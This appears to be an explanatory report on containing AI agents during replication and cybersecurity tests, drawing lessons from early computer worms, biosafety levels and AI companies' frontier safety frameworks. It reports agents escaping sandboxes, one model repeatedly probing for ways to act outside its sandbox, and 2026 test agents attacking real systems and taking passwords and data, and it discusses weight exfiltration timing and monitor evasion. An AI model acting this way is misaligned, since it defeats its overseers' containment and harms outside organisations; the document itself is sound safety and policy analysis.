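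Ray (1996) later claimed that this gave "absolute security". That is too strong, because the protection depends on the software that runs the simulation, and a flaw in that software could let a program escape. Ray's plans for a version that would link many computers were more careful. In *Containment*, Ray (1995) proposed that the simulation software, which did not evolve, should carry all messages between machines. He would also monitor the overall traffic and set hard limits on how much each program could send. Sun Microsystems hired an independent security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the design.

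Ray gave up very little to get this protection. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so he needed a more forgiving simulated computer for his research anyway. AI evaluators face a harder choice, because a test in which an agent's commands meant nothing on a real computer would be very safe but would measure little of what the agent could do on one.

### Misjudged spread, shared networks and late stops

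These programmers misjudged code they had written themselves. Shoch and Hupp set the size of their worm and Morris chose his own copying rule, but all three were wrong about what would follow. Cohen had planned for a takeover but did not expect it in minutes. Evaluators have less basis for predicting what an AI agent will do, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line.

In each of the accidents, the code was also on a network used by people outside the project. Shoch and Hupp borrowed their colleagues' computers, Morris used the public internet, and Stuxnet's makers sent it through companies that did business with others. Cohen's first trials also ran on a shared machine, where only his manual controls protected the other users. Separation worked where someone had arranged it beforehand, as with the classified systems in 1988.

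A stop mechanism is of little use if the accident can disable it. Xerox recovered the fastest because its stop message already existed, every piece of the worm was built to shut down on receiving it, and the network could still carry it. Morris had to write his message during the emergency and send it over the network that his worm had clogged.

### Fixed programs and adaptive agents

Most of these programs followed fixed instructions. The Morris worm could try only the methods Morris had given it, so once researchers had taken one copy apart they understood the rest, and a repaired machine was safe from it. Some programs did change. Stuxnet's makers released new versions, a copy of the Xerox worm probably became corrupted, and Tierra's programs changed at random. But none could examine an obstacle and work out a way round it.

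An AI agent can find gaps in its containment, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it got past both its sandbox and the barrier behind it. If evaluators close the gap an agent used, it may find another, so repairing flaws afterward, which ended the Morris worm outbreak, is a much weaker remedy for an escaped agent.

In another respect, a model is easier to contain than a worm, because its weights are large and need expensive hardware, while the old programs were small and could run on ordinary computers. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the 119-gigabyte file from the experiments by Air and colleagues would take more than two and a half hours to copy. Two terabytes, a low figure for the weights that Anthropic describes, would take almost two days. The Morris worm reached several sites within three hours of its release. A slow transfer gives a monitor time to notice it, and a copy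 that arrives on an unsuitable machine can't run.

This advantage has limits. Connections inside data centres can be a hundred times faster, which would cut two days to less than half an hour. The delay therefore exists only if the developer restricts the speed. An agent may also be able to reach suitable hardware, as agents could in those experiments.

The size of the weights does not prevent an agent from doing harm at a distance while its model stays on the developer's servers, as happened in the 2026 incidents. The developer then has an advantage that Morris lacked, because shutting off the model stops the agent everywhere at once, but this does not stop any ordinary program the agent has left on another machine. Such a program can be as small as the old worms, and the experience with them applies directly.

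The case for separate networks is stronger for an AI agent, because it can search a shared network for routes that its evaluators overlooked. There is also still a case for preparing a stop mechanism, but evaluators can't reuse the Xerox design unchanged, because it worked only if every piece of the worm responded to the stop message. Evaluators can't assume that an agent will cooperate, so their mechanism has to act on the machines and connections the agent depends on.

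Limits written into the program are harder to apply to AI agents. Shoch and Hupp could leave out the code for writing to disks, and Cohen could require his own approval for every infection. An agent with a command line has general tools and can often write whatever code is missing. Its evaluators therefore have to put the limits in its environment, as Ray did, but they lack the protection he got from using a language that no real computer can run.

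## How do biosafety levels decide how much containment an experiment needs?

Microbiologists also contain viruses by controlling their environment, since a virus can't follow instructions. They grade laboratories on a scale of four biosafety levels, which AI companies have since borrowed for their own risk tiers. The levels describe laboratories and the work done in them rather than organisms, so scientists choose a level by considering both the organism and what they plan to do with it.

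The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the main American reference, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The first edition came out in 1984 and the sixth in 2020. The manual is advisory, and CDC stresses that it did not write it as a regulation, although some people use it as one.

NIH's own guidelines are more binding. An institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources, must apply the guidelines to all such research, including projects that somebody else funds, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. The guidelines followed the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes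 a third reference, the *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, for laboratories around the world.

### The four levels

Each biosafety level combines working practices, safety equipment and a type of building. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, from an older edition of the manual, ranks the levels by how well they protect laboratory staff, the environment and the surrounding community.

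| Level | Organisms it suits | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood organisms not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard good practice on an open bench | A sink for washing hands |
| 2 | Organisms that cause human disease, mainly through cuts, swallowing or splashes | Limited access, warning signs, gloves and face protection as needed; enclosed cabinets for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets | An autoclave, which sterilises waste with steam |
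| 3 | Organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Controlled access; cabinets for all work with open material | Two sets of doors; air flows into the laboratory and does not recirculate |
| 4 | Dangerous organisms that may spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply; staff change clothes on entry and shower on leaving | A separate building or isolated zone with its own air and decontamination systems |

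Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. Cabinets and protective clothing are primary barriers, which protect the person working with the organism. The building is a secondary barrier, which protects everyone else if the organism gets past the primary barriers. Level 1 work has little need for either, because a spill would do little harm. At level 3 the organism can travel through the air, so containment depends much more on the building.

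Whether an organism needs level 4 also depends partly on whether doctors could treat an infection after an accident. Florida State University's *BSL-4* gives Marburg virus as an example of a level 4 organism, and lists the lack of a vaccine or therapy among the reasons for using that level. Without a treatment, nearly all the protection has to come from preventing exposure. An escaped AI model would raise a similar problem, because its developer may be unable to recall it.

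Containment depends partly on staff at every biosafety level. According to CDC guidance on choosing precautions, a laboratory's ability to control a hazard depends on the training, technical skill and good habits of everyone in it, and on whether the safety equipment works properly. Two laboratories with identical rooms may therefore differ in what they can do safely.

### How a laboratory assigns a level

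The process starts by distinguishing hazard from risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a virus in a freezer. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* defines risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm combined with the severity of that harm. The same virus therefore poses less risk in a sealed tube than in an open dish, even though the disease it causes is just as severe.

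At Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, for example, the assessor considers how hazardous the biological material is, who or what it could infect, and how it could reach them. The laboratory then follows the steps in the American manual.

The person in charge of an experiment starts with an initial assessment of the organism's hazards. Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups, mostly by how serious a disease they cause in people and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The risk group suggests a starting biosafety level. For example, genetic work on a Risk Group 2 organism usually takes place at Biosafety Level 2.

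Second, the laboratory looks at the hazards of the procedure. Work that could release droplets into the air creates a route to infection that would not exist if the organism stayed in a closed container. The quantity and concentration of the organism matter too. The laboratory then chooses a final level and can add precautions where the work needs them.

Before the work begins, the laboratory also has to consider whether its staff and equipment can handle it safely. If they can't, the work is less safe than its biosafety level suggests. CDC's guidance has no formula for combining these judgements into a score, and two competent assessors could reach different answers.

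For work covered by the NIH guidelines, a local institutional biosafety committee checks that judgement. NIH says the committee reviews and oversees nearly all such research at its institution. Suppose a university scientist wants to add a gene to a bacterium in Risk Group 2. The scientist explains the planned work and proposes Level 2. The committee can accept the proposal or ask for stronger containment, and the experiment cannot start until the committee approves it.

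Some experiments need approval from NIH as well as the committee. They include certain deliberate transfers of drug resistance to microorganisms, where an accident could make a disease harder to treat. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers to register an experiment if they are unsure which category it falls into, which leads to a review instead of an exemption.

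Risk assessment continues after an experiment is approved. In the slides *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, Potts, an official who oversees biological risk, describes the sixth edition's method as a cycle of six steps. The last stage of WHO's process is also a review of the risks and controls. A new procedure, a change of staff or a fault in the equipment can make an earlier decision wrong even when the organism is the same.

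### What laboratories do when they know too little

An assessor often has decades of evidence about an organism, including how it infects people and how ill it makes them. Much of that evidence is missing for a new organism, so CDC's guidance says it is prudent to consider additional safeguards until more data are available.

The rule for Level 4 is more specific. According to Florida State University's summary, laboratories should also use this level for organisms that closely resemble known Level 4 organisms in the way the immune system recognises them. The work stays at Level 4 until scientists have enough data to decide whether to keep it there or move it to a lower level.

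AI evaluators could follow the same principle by starting with the containment that suited the most capable similar model and relaxing it only when evidence supports doing so. But an agent's results depend on its tools, so evidence that justified weaker containment in one test may not justify it when the same model is tested with different tools.

### One virus, several levels of containment

The organism alone doesn't determine the biosafety level. WHO compares three kinds of work with the virus that causes COVID-19. People do rapid tests outside laboratories. Laboratories run PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. Virus isolation, in which laboratory staff grow live virus from a sample, requires heightened controls because it produces more infectious material.

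A single biosafety level for all COVID-19 work would have been too strict for some tasks or too lax for others. If health authorities had required the precautions for growing the virus for every rapid test, very few people could have been tested. Laboratory staff would have been at risk if they had been allowed to grow the virus with only the precautions used for a rapid test.

Earlier editions of WHO's manual described organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. Many people came to assume that the two numbers had to match, so a Risk Group 3 organism would always need a Level 3 laboratory. The fourth edition drops this fixed pairing and recommends that laboratories assess each piece of work and choose controls to suit the risk. This approach builds on a framework from the third edition.

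The current WHO manual starts with core requirements, such as good working practice, competent staff, suitable facilities and a plan for emergencies. Laboratories add heightened control measures where the assessment shows they are needed. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022), from the biosafety association ABSA International, lists maximum containment measures as a further section of the manual. So WHO has kept graded containment but changed the way laboratories decide how much containment they need.

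WHO had both a scientific and a practical reason for this approach. Advanced laboratories are expensive, so a country that reserves them for the work that needs them can test more people and do more research. WHO argues that its approach uses limited resources better without compromising safety.

The American manual has kept its four levels, but much of its reasoning is the same. CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the manual's core principle, meaning that the assessment is based on the planned work. CDC also says that no single document could list every possible combination of risks and precautions.

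Case-by-case assessment relies more on the person doing it than fixed levels do. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a laboratory has the doors and airflow that Level 3 requires, but it is harder to check whether an assessor gave enough weight to an unusual procedure, especially if the assessor works for the institution that wants the experiment to go ahead. Fixed levels match containment to risk less accurately, but they leave less room for optimistic arguments. A sensible compromise is to let assessors raise containment freely but require a second opinion before they lower it.

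### Who can lower the level

Under the current NIH guidelines, a biosafety committee must get NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any research project, according to a table in NIH (2026) that compares the guidelines with a proposed replacement. The whole committee must also take part in the review, because the guidelines do not let it delegate approval to one member or a small group.

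The replacement, which NIH published as a draft in August 2026, would relax both rules for less dangerous work. Committees could lower containment for Risk Group 2 organisms without asking NIH. For Risk Groups 3 and 4, NIH would have to approve the first request to lower containment for an organism, but a committee could approve later requests for the same organism. One member or a subset of the committee could approve some routine work, such as research with well-understood cell lines.

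The draft would also extend the rules to natural organisms that cause human disease. The current guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so they do not apply to research on a dangerous virus in its natural form, though other federal regulations cover some such organisms. The new policy would also cover toxins and most genetically modified organisms, but not genetically modified plants.

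NIH also asks in its *Request for Comment* (2026) whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, "particularly when agents are being genetically modified". An organism's risk group is based on its known properties, which genetic modification can change. If an experiment is meant to create something new, its hazard has to be estimated from the expected result as well as the starting material.

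The biosafety level also affects what a laboratory must report. Institutions currently have thirty days to tell NIH about significant problems, violations and research-related accidents or illnesses, but they must report a clear exposure at Level 2 immediately. At Levels 3 and 4, they must immediately report even a potential exposure. The stricter rule makes sense because waiting to find out whether somebody is infected could give a dangerous organism time to spread.

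Under the draft, institutions would report every incident at Levels 3 and 4 to NIH, along with possible laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, and breaches of the rules at any level. They would handle many minor incidents themselves but would have to post all reports on a public website, including those on minor incidents. Today people can request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which is slower and requires knowing that there is something to ask for.

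### Failures that a level does not prevent

A biosafety level specifies the barriers a laboratory should have, but somebody still has to check that the barriers work and that everything leaving the laboratory is safe. Well-known laboratory accidents include smallpox in Birmingham in 1978, the SARS infections of 2003 and 2004, foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in 2007 and the anthrax incident at the CDC in 2014. The controls that fail can be quite ordinary, such as an inactivation step that nobody has verified, or shared drains whose users dispute who is responsible for them.

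Inactivation means making an organism harmless, usually so that staff can study the material elsewhere. This step is particularly important because people relax precautions afterwards. If it fails and nobody notices, live organisms can pass through every barrier of a high-level laboratory in a container that everyone believes is safe. The staff who receive it may have little protection and no reason to suspect they need more. The only defence is to verify that inactivation worked before the material leaves. The sixth edition of the American manual has a new appendix on inactivation and verification.

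Shared drains create a different weakness, because a laboratory's containment includes its waste pipes as well as its cabinets and doors. If two organisations use the same pipes, each may believe the other is maintaining them. A higher biosafety level for the rooms would not settle who should inspect and repair the drains. The drains need a named owner with the authority and money to do that work.

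AI tests have equivalents of both. Evaluators move files and records out of a sandbox after a test, and several sandboxes may depend on the same outside system. Evaluators need to treat each of these connections as part of the containment and make someone responsible for checking it.

### The rules for the most dangerous research in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research instead of requiring stricter containment. This is research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent also counts.

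The policy replaces one from 2024 and, by its own description, shifts from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Researchers have to consider what an experiment could produce, whichever organism they start with. The ban covers research that is meant to produce one of the seven outcomes, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of doing so.

A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive funding after a review. An experiment belongs here if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial" likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not put a number on this threshold.

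The scientist in charge must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a review group at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. The group must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If a funding agency is considering the proposal, the scientist and the group also write a plan for changing the experiment and adding safeguards so that no banned research takes place.

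The plan then goes to a single national review body, which should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. Under the policy, this body is meant to be independent, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision on each grant. Its independence will depend heavily on whom they appoint and whether they follow its advice. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

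The weak point is the scientist's first answer, because a wrong "no" could keep an experiment out of the special review. To catch wrong answers, funding agencies check the statements, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. Institutions and scientists who break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

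Scientists must also keep assessing the work once it is under way. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop it at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours, even if no one has confirmed that it has. The rule is demanding but necessary, because an experiment can produce a result that its reviewers did not expect.

The policy's coverage has gaps. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, while those that do receive it must look for such research in their privately funded projects and report it each year. The policy does not ban purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, though a White House office will convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

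The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The society warns that stopping this research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely.

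The disagreement is partly about whether containment can ever be good enough. Better laboratories lower the probability of an accident, but they do much less to limit the damage if a newly dangerous virus gets out, and they do nothing about published knowledge of how to make it. A ban, however, gives up whatever the research would have taught about natural threats. The government has concluded that the benefits of this class of experiment do not outweigh the risks.

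Much of the new system was unfinished in mid-November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, reports that NIH was still considering its draft biosafety policy after the comment period closed on 19 October. The existing guidelines apply until a final version takes effect. Under the July policy, institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review groups. Research that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work remained paused while the agency prepared its own requirements.

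## Do AI companies' risk tiers do what biosafety levels do?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which were based on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for models that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and Level 2 was for those showing early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reached Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left Level 4 and above to be defined later.

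METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety policy. Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds new protections.

### How Anthropic's levels changed

Under Anthropic's first policy, the ability to replicate autonomously could alone move a model up a level. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if a model reached the checkpoint, the company would evaluate it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic had set the original threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that the level of replication ability it had first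 considered did not require Level 3 protections.

The same revision narrowed the term ASL, which had covered both models and safeguards, to safeguards alone. This brought the scheme closer to biosafety, where organisms and laboratories have separate grades.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped listing the controls that future models would need. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. It still uses ASLs to name its existing protections, mainly those of ASL-3. WHO made a similar change when it stopped tying each risk group to a laboratory level, but it kept a set of core requirements for every laboratory. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent for capability tests.

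### What the three frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no threshold for replication or self-exfiltration. The closest threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and evade oversight. A system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic does not name a test for this because it thinks it is too early to specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

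Anthropic promises to describe its own models' abilities and tendencies, as well as its monitoring, in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its stricter recommendations for the whole industry call for a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage, probably supported by limits on the systems' access and monitoring of their use inside the company. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe.

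In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), the threshold closest to self-replication covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out relevant facts about its surroundings and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this threshold when, without extra protections, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company checks for this with early warning evaluations. It then assesses the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

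Google recommends stronger security for model weights once a model substantially speeds up AI research, and stronger still once it can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. The company notes that these measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. However, they depend on the model's skill at research, so a model that was very good at escaping sandboxes but mediocre at research would not trigger them. It might reach the separate threshold for cyber attacks, which carries a lower level of security.

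OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own rules for severe risks. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model is rated High in any of these, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. Autonomous replication is only a research category, which OpenAI studies without a threshold that triggers controls.

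OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can complete complex tasks and deceive people in narrow situations when prompted. A model in the middle tier works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control. OpenAI's examples for the highest tier include acquiring resources despite active countermeasures, which is close to autonomous replication.

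OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. They apply to its released models and sometimes to models it uses internally. Before release, the company runs evaluations as proxies for the real risk, and it may add expert testing. It treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the text dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had not published a new version by early December.

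### Controls before and after the test

A biosafety level applies before an experiment starts. In the three company frameworks, evaluators usually test the model first, compare the result with a threshold, and add controls if the model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 followed this order closely. It allowed the company to release or store a model if testing showed that the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

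Controls chosen in response to a test result can protect later tests, including tests of the next model, but not the test that produced the result. This arrangement works reasonably well if models' abilities grow slowly, but badly if a new model is much more capable than the last one.

This gap is explicit in Google's framework. Once a model has reached the stealth threshold, the framework requires Google to reduce the remaining risk "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development". A capability evaluation would normally count as development.

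Some clauses do affect test conditions. Weight security applies for as long as a company holds the weights, including during a test. At its Security Level 2+, Google may use measures such as "mandating that the processing of untrusted inputs occurs within sandboxed environments". This sandbox is meant to protect Google from harmful material coming in, but a replication test also needs a barrier that stops the agent getting out.

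Anthropic came closer in October 2024, when its revised ASL-3 rules required "a combination of access controls and monitoring" for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. These rules did cover test conditions, but they governed who could use the model and whether that use was monitored, not which systems an agent could reach. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and the current one includes a plan to log all critical AI development activities, which would presumably cover the more dangerous evaluations.

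The strongest exception is OpenAI's Critical rating, because it requires safeguards during development. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, the model it released in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, which describes Astra as the first model to receive it. Any test of Astra after the August announcement therefore took place under rules that applied before the rating was final.

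The model that broke into Hugging Face in July had no such protection. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring it, because the company had underestimated what it could do. Under a biosafety approach, OpenAI would have considered what the model was about to do as well as its ability. A cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards would have justified monitoring even a weaker model.

OpenAI has since written rules for the test environment itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced higher standards for the places where it trains and evaluates models. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. The proposal resembles approval by a biosafety committee,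 but it covers training rather than capability tests. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes containment for both.

These rules appear in blog posts, but OpenAI has not yet put them into a published framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the August measures as emergency safeguards that the next framework may or may not make permanent. The published frameworks therefore mostly attach controls to test results, though this is less true of what OpenAI has done since August.

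### Where the comparison holds

AI companies' risk tiers and biosafety levels both call for stronger barriers against greater hazards, and both recognise that excessive containment has drawbacks. Google recommends only Security Level 2+ for models that greatly help cyber attackers, because it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much. For models that can fully automate AI research, it recommends Level 4 despite this drawback. WHO similarly advises countries to reserve expensive laboratories for the work that needs them.

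AI risk tiers and biosafety levels also both use independent layers of protection. Anthropic's plan for ASL-3, reproduced in Anthropic (2026), puts several protections around the weights. Staff need approval from more than one person and get only temporary access, and fake weights set off an alarm if an intruder touches them. The test of Claude Mythos Preview showed the value of a separate layer, because the model got past two barriers but its weights were behind a third.

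Biologists also assess the procedure, which is the part of their approach that AI companies have borrowed least. The companies' frameworks do account for how a model will be used. Google, for example, treats a small private release as less risky than a public one. But the frameworks don't apply the same reasoning to evaluations, even though asking a model about replication and telling it to replicate are as different as running a rapid COVID-19 test and growing the virus. Companies could add this distinction without otherwise changing their thresholds.

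### Objections to the comparison

Evaluators know much less about a new model than biologists usually know about an organism. The usual solution is to presume a higher tier until tests justify a lower one, as laboratories do with organisms that resemble known Level 4 agents. AI companies already do this occasionally. OpenAI did it with Astra and, according to its governance framework, in other cases where it could not show that a model was below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly stronger models, whether or not they crossed that threshold.

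Presuming a higher tier has drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, according to Constantin. If companies can never rule out the higher tier, they must always presume it, and the tiers no longer separate dangerous tests from routine ones. Even the highest tier's controls may be too weak. In OpenAI's top tier for loss of control, monitoring by definition cannot reliably catch the model. A developer that has to presume this tier may need to drop the test or run only parts of it.

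These drawbacks are a reason to apply the presumption only to particular tests, not to everything a model does. Evaluators could presume the worst when an agent has tools and a task that rewards escape, and use ordinary precautions when the model is only answering questions.

An AI agent, unlike a virus, can look for gaps in its containment, which is a harder problem for the comparison with biosafety levels. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it.

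Layered barriers give less protection when their failures are correlated. Suppose that each of two barriers fails in one test out of 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one test out of 10,000. But an agent skilled enough to get through the first barrier may also be good at getting through the second. If it gets through the second in half the tests where it gets through the first, both barriers fail in one test out of 200, which is 50 times as often. Layers still help, but evaluators can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates unless the failures are independent.

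Computer security offers a better model than biosafety does here, because its defenders expect an intelligent opponent. Google and Anthropic both refer to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which grade protection of model weights by the kind of attacker it should stop. But RAND had outside attackers and disloyal staff in mind. Google says the scale was not specifically designed for a model exfiltrating itself, but uses it as the most useful reference available. An agent under test starts inside the developer's systems and may know more about them than a stranger would. A standard for replication tests would therefore need biosafety's approach to decide how much protection an experiment deserves, and security testing to find out whether the barriers withstand an agent as capable as the one being tested.

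Biosafety levels exist partly because living organisms reproduce, so the ease of copying AI models is not a reason to reject the comparison, although it is sometimes given as one. Copies of a weights file are exact and hard to recall. Like the lack of a treatment for a disease, the difficulty of recalling them is a reason for a higher level of containment, not a different system. Evaluators also have an advantage over microbiologists, because they can use a dummy file and reset the whole test environment afterwards.

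AI companies' risk tiers least resemble biosafety levels when it comes to inspection. A university biosafety committee answers to NIH, which can threaten an institution's funding. AI companies wrote their own frameworks and mostly judge their own compliance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside organisation must review a Risk Report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The other is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. A separate outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

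In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomes Anthropic's reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique in the newsletter Frontier Risk, similarly describes Google's new governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited.

Biosafety also began without a strong inspectorate, and it still relies on an advisory manual and on committees inside the institutions that run the experiments. AI companies could therefore start with local committees and written rules, but these may not be enough. From the start, NIH could withhold money, and no public body has equivalent power over a company that pays for its own research.

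AI companies also let their precautions depend on their competitors, whereas a laboratory could not drop to Biosafety Level 2 just because another laboratory had been careless with the same virus. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might loosen its requirements if a rival had already released a similarly risky model. Google may accept less security for a model if other models with similar abilities have weaker protection.

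The companies' argument is reasonable for releasing models, because withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm if the public can already download a similar one. The argument is much weaker for testing, because an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems during an evaluation does the same harm whether or not a rival's model could have done it too.

### One model in three tests

Suppose a company has trained a new model that nobody has tested yet. Its predecessor completed most component tests of replication. Evaluators plan to give the new model a question test, a component test and a full replication attempt, all with the usual classifiers switched off.

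The model is the same in each test, so a system based only on the model's ability would prescribe the same containment for all three. Biosafety reasoning starts from the procedure as well:

| Test | What an accident could cause | What to require beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Question test: the model answers questions and has no tools | Somebody leaks or misuses the answers | Normal security for the weights and limits on who can read the answers |
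| Component test: an agent moves a dummy file to a second test machine | The agent reaches real systems, although the file itself is harmless | Containment that would hold the most capable similar model, live monitoring, and a check that no stand-in connects to a real service |
| Whole attempt: an agent breaks into a test machine and starts a working copy there | A copy runs outside the test and makes others | The strongest containment available, approval from people outside the test team, and a plan for finding and stopping copies |

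The evaluators would run the tests in this order and review the containment after each one. A surprisingly good score on the component test would be a reason to stop and strengthen the containment, but a poor score would not by itself justify weaker containment for the whole attempt.

If the model belonged to Anthropic, its weights would have at least ASL-3 protection throughout. The evaluators could switch the classifiers off, because ASL-3 allows exemptions for trusted users. The policy would not require a sandbox for any of the tests or treat the whole attempt differently from the questions. Most of its specific duties apply after the tests, when Anthropic would include relevant results in its next Risk Report. Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis within 30 days if it had deployed the model internally and decided that the model posed significantly greater risks from sabotage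 or automated research than those it had already analysed publicly. The policy does not specify whether running a model in a test counts as deploying it internally.

Google could use the tests as early warning evaluations, but its framework would not set the containment for them. If the component test came first and showed that the model had reached the stealth threshold, and Google then classed the whole attempt as a high-risk internal deployment, a governance body would have to accept the remaining risk before the attempt began. This body would be the closest equivalent to a biosafety committee in any of the three frameworks. But Google's examples of such deployments are building internal security systems and automating AI research, so the review would happen only if someone decided that a replication test also counted as one.

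Under OpenAI's published framework, containment would depend largely on the model's cybersecurity rating. If the model were rated High, the main requirements would apply before release. If OpenAI presumed a Critical rating, it would need safeguards during development that covered the question test and the two more dangerous ones.

OpenAI's newer monitoring rules do depend on the procedure. From 7 August the company monitored all of Astra's work with tools, Constantin reports. By November it monitored every internal use of a model that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That rule would cover both the component test and the whole attempt, but might not cover the question test. It treats an agent moving a dummy file the same as one starting a working copy of a model, although only the second could leave copies that OpenAI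 cannot switch off.

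## Which controls failed when AI tests reached real systems in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real computer systems during tests and attacked some of those systems. These were cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find and use weaknesses in practice systems, and none asked a model to copy itself. Many were capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

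Anthropic found no self-exfiltration in the three cases it reported in July, and the other published reports do not describe any model copying out its weights. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. OpenAI's technical report lists passwords, data and code that its agents took, but no weights. The incidents therefore do not show that a model can replicate, but they are evidence about containment. A replication test would depend on the same kinds of sandboxes, network limits and monitoring.

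### OpenAI's shared package store

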